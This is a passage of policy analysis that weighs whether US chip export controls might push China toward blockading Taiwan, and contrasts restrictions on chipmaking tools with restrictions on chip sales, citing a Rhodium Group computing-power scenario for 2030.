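A more worrying argument is that if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that China was losing, they might blockade Taiwan to cut off the American supply of chips. Nvidia would then lose most of its new processors, while Huawei could keep producing with SMIC.

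Both arguments have good replies. China still had much to lose in 2024, when it imported $385 billion of semiconductors, and most ordinary chips can still be sold to it legally. A blockade would not remove the processors already in American data centres, so the United States would keep a large advantage for years. Seizing TSMC's fabs would gain China little, because they could not run for long without foreign parts, materials and engineers. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry. But no outsider knows how much chips matter to Chinese leaders when they consider a war, and a small increase in the risk of war could outweigh a large commercial or technical gain.

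The argument applies mainly to restrictions on finished chips. Tool restrictions increase dependence on Taiwan, since a country that cannot make advanced chips has more reason to keep buying them there. Someone who worried most about Taiwan could therefore support strict limits on tools and looser limits on chip sales. In Rhodium Group's permissive scenario, which loosens access to computing power through rental instead of chip sales, the United States would still have five times China's computing power in 2030 if Chinese chip production stayed weak.
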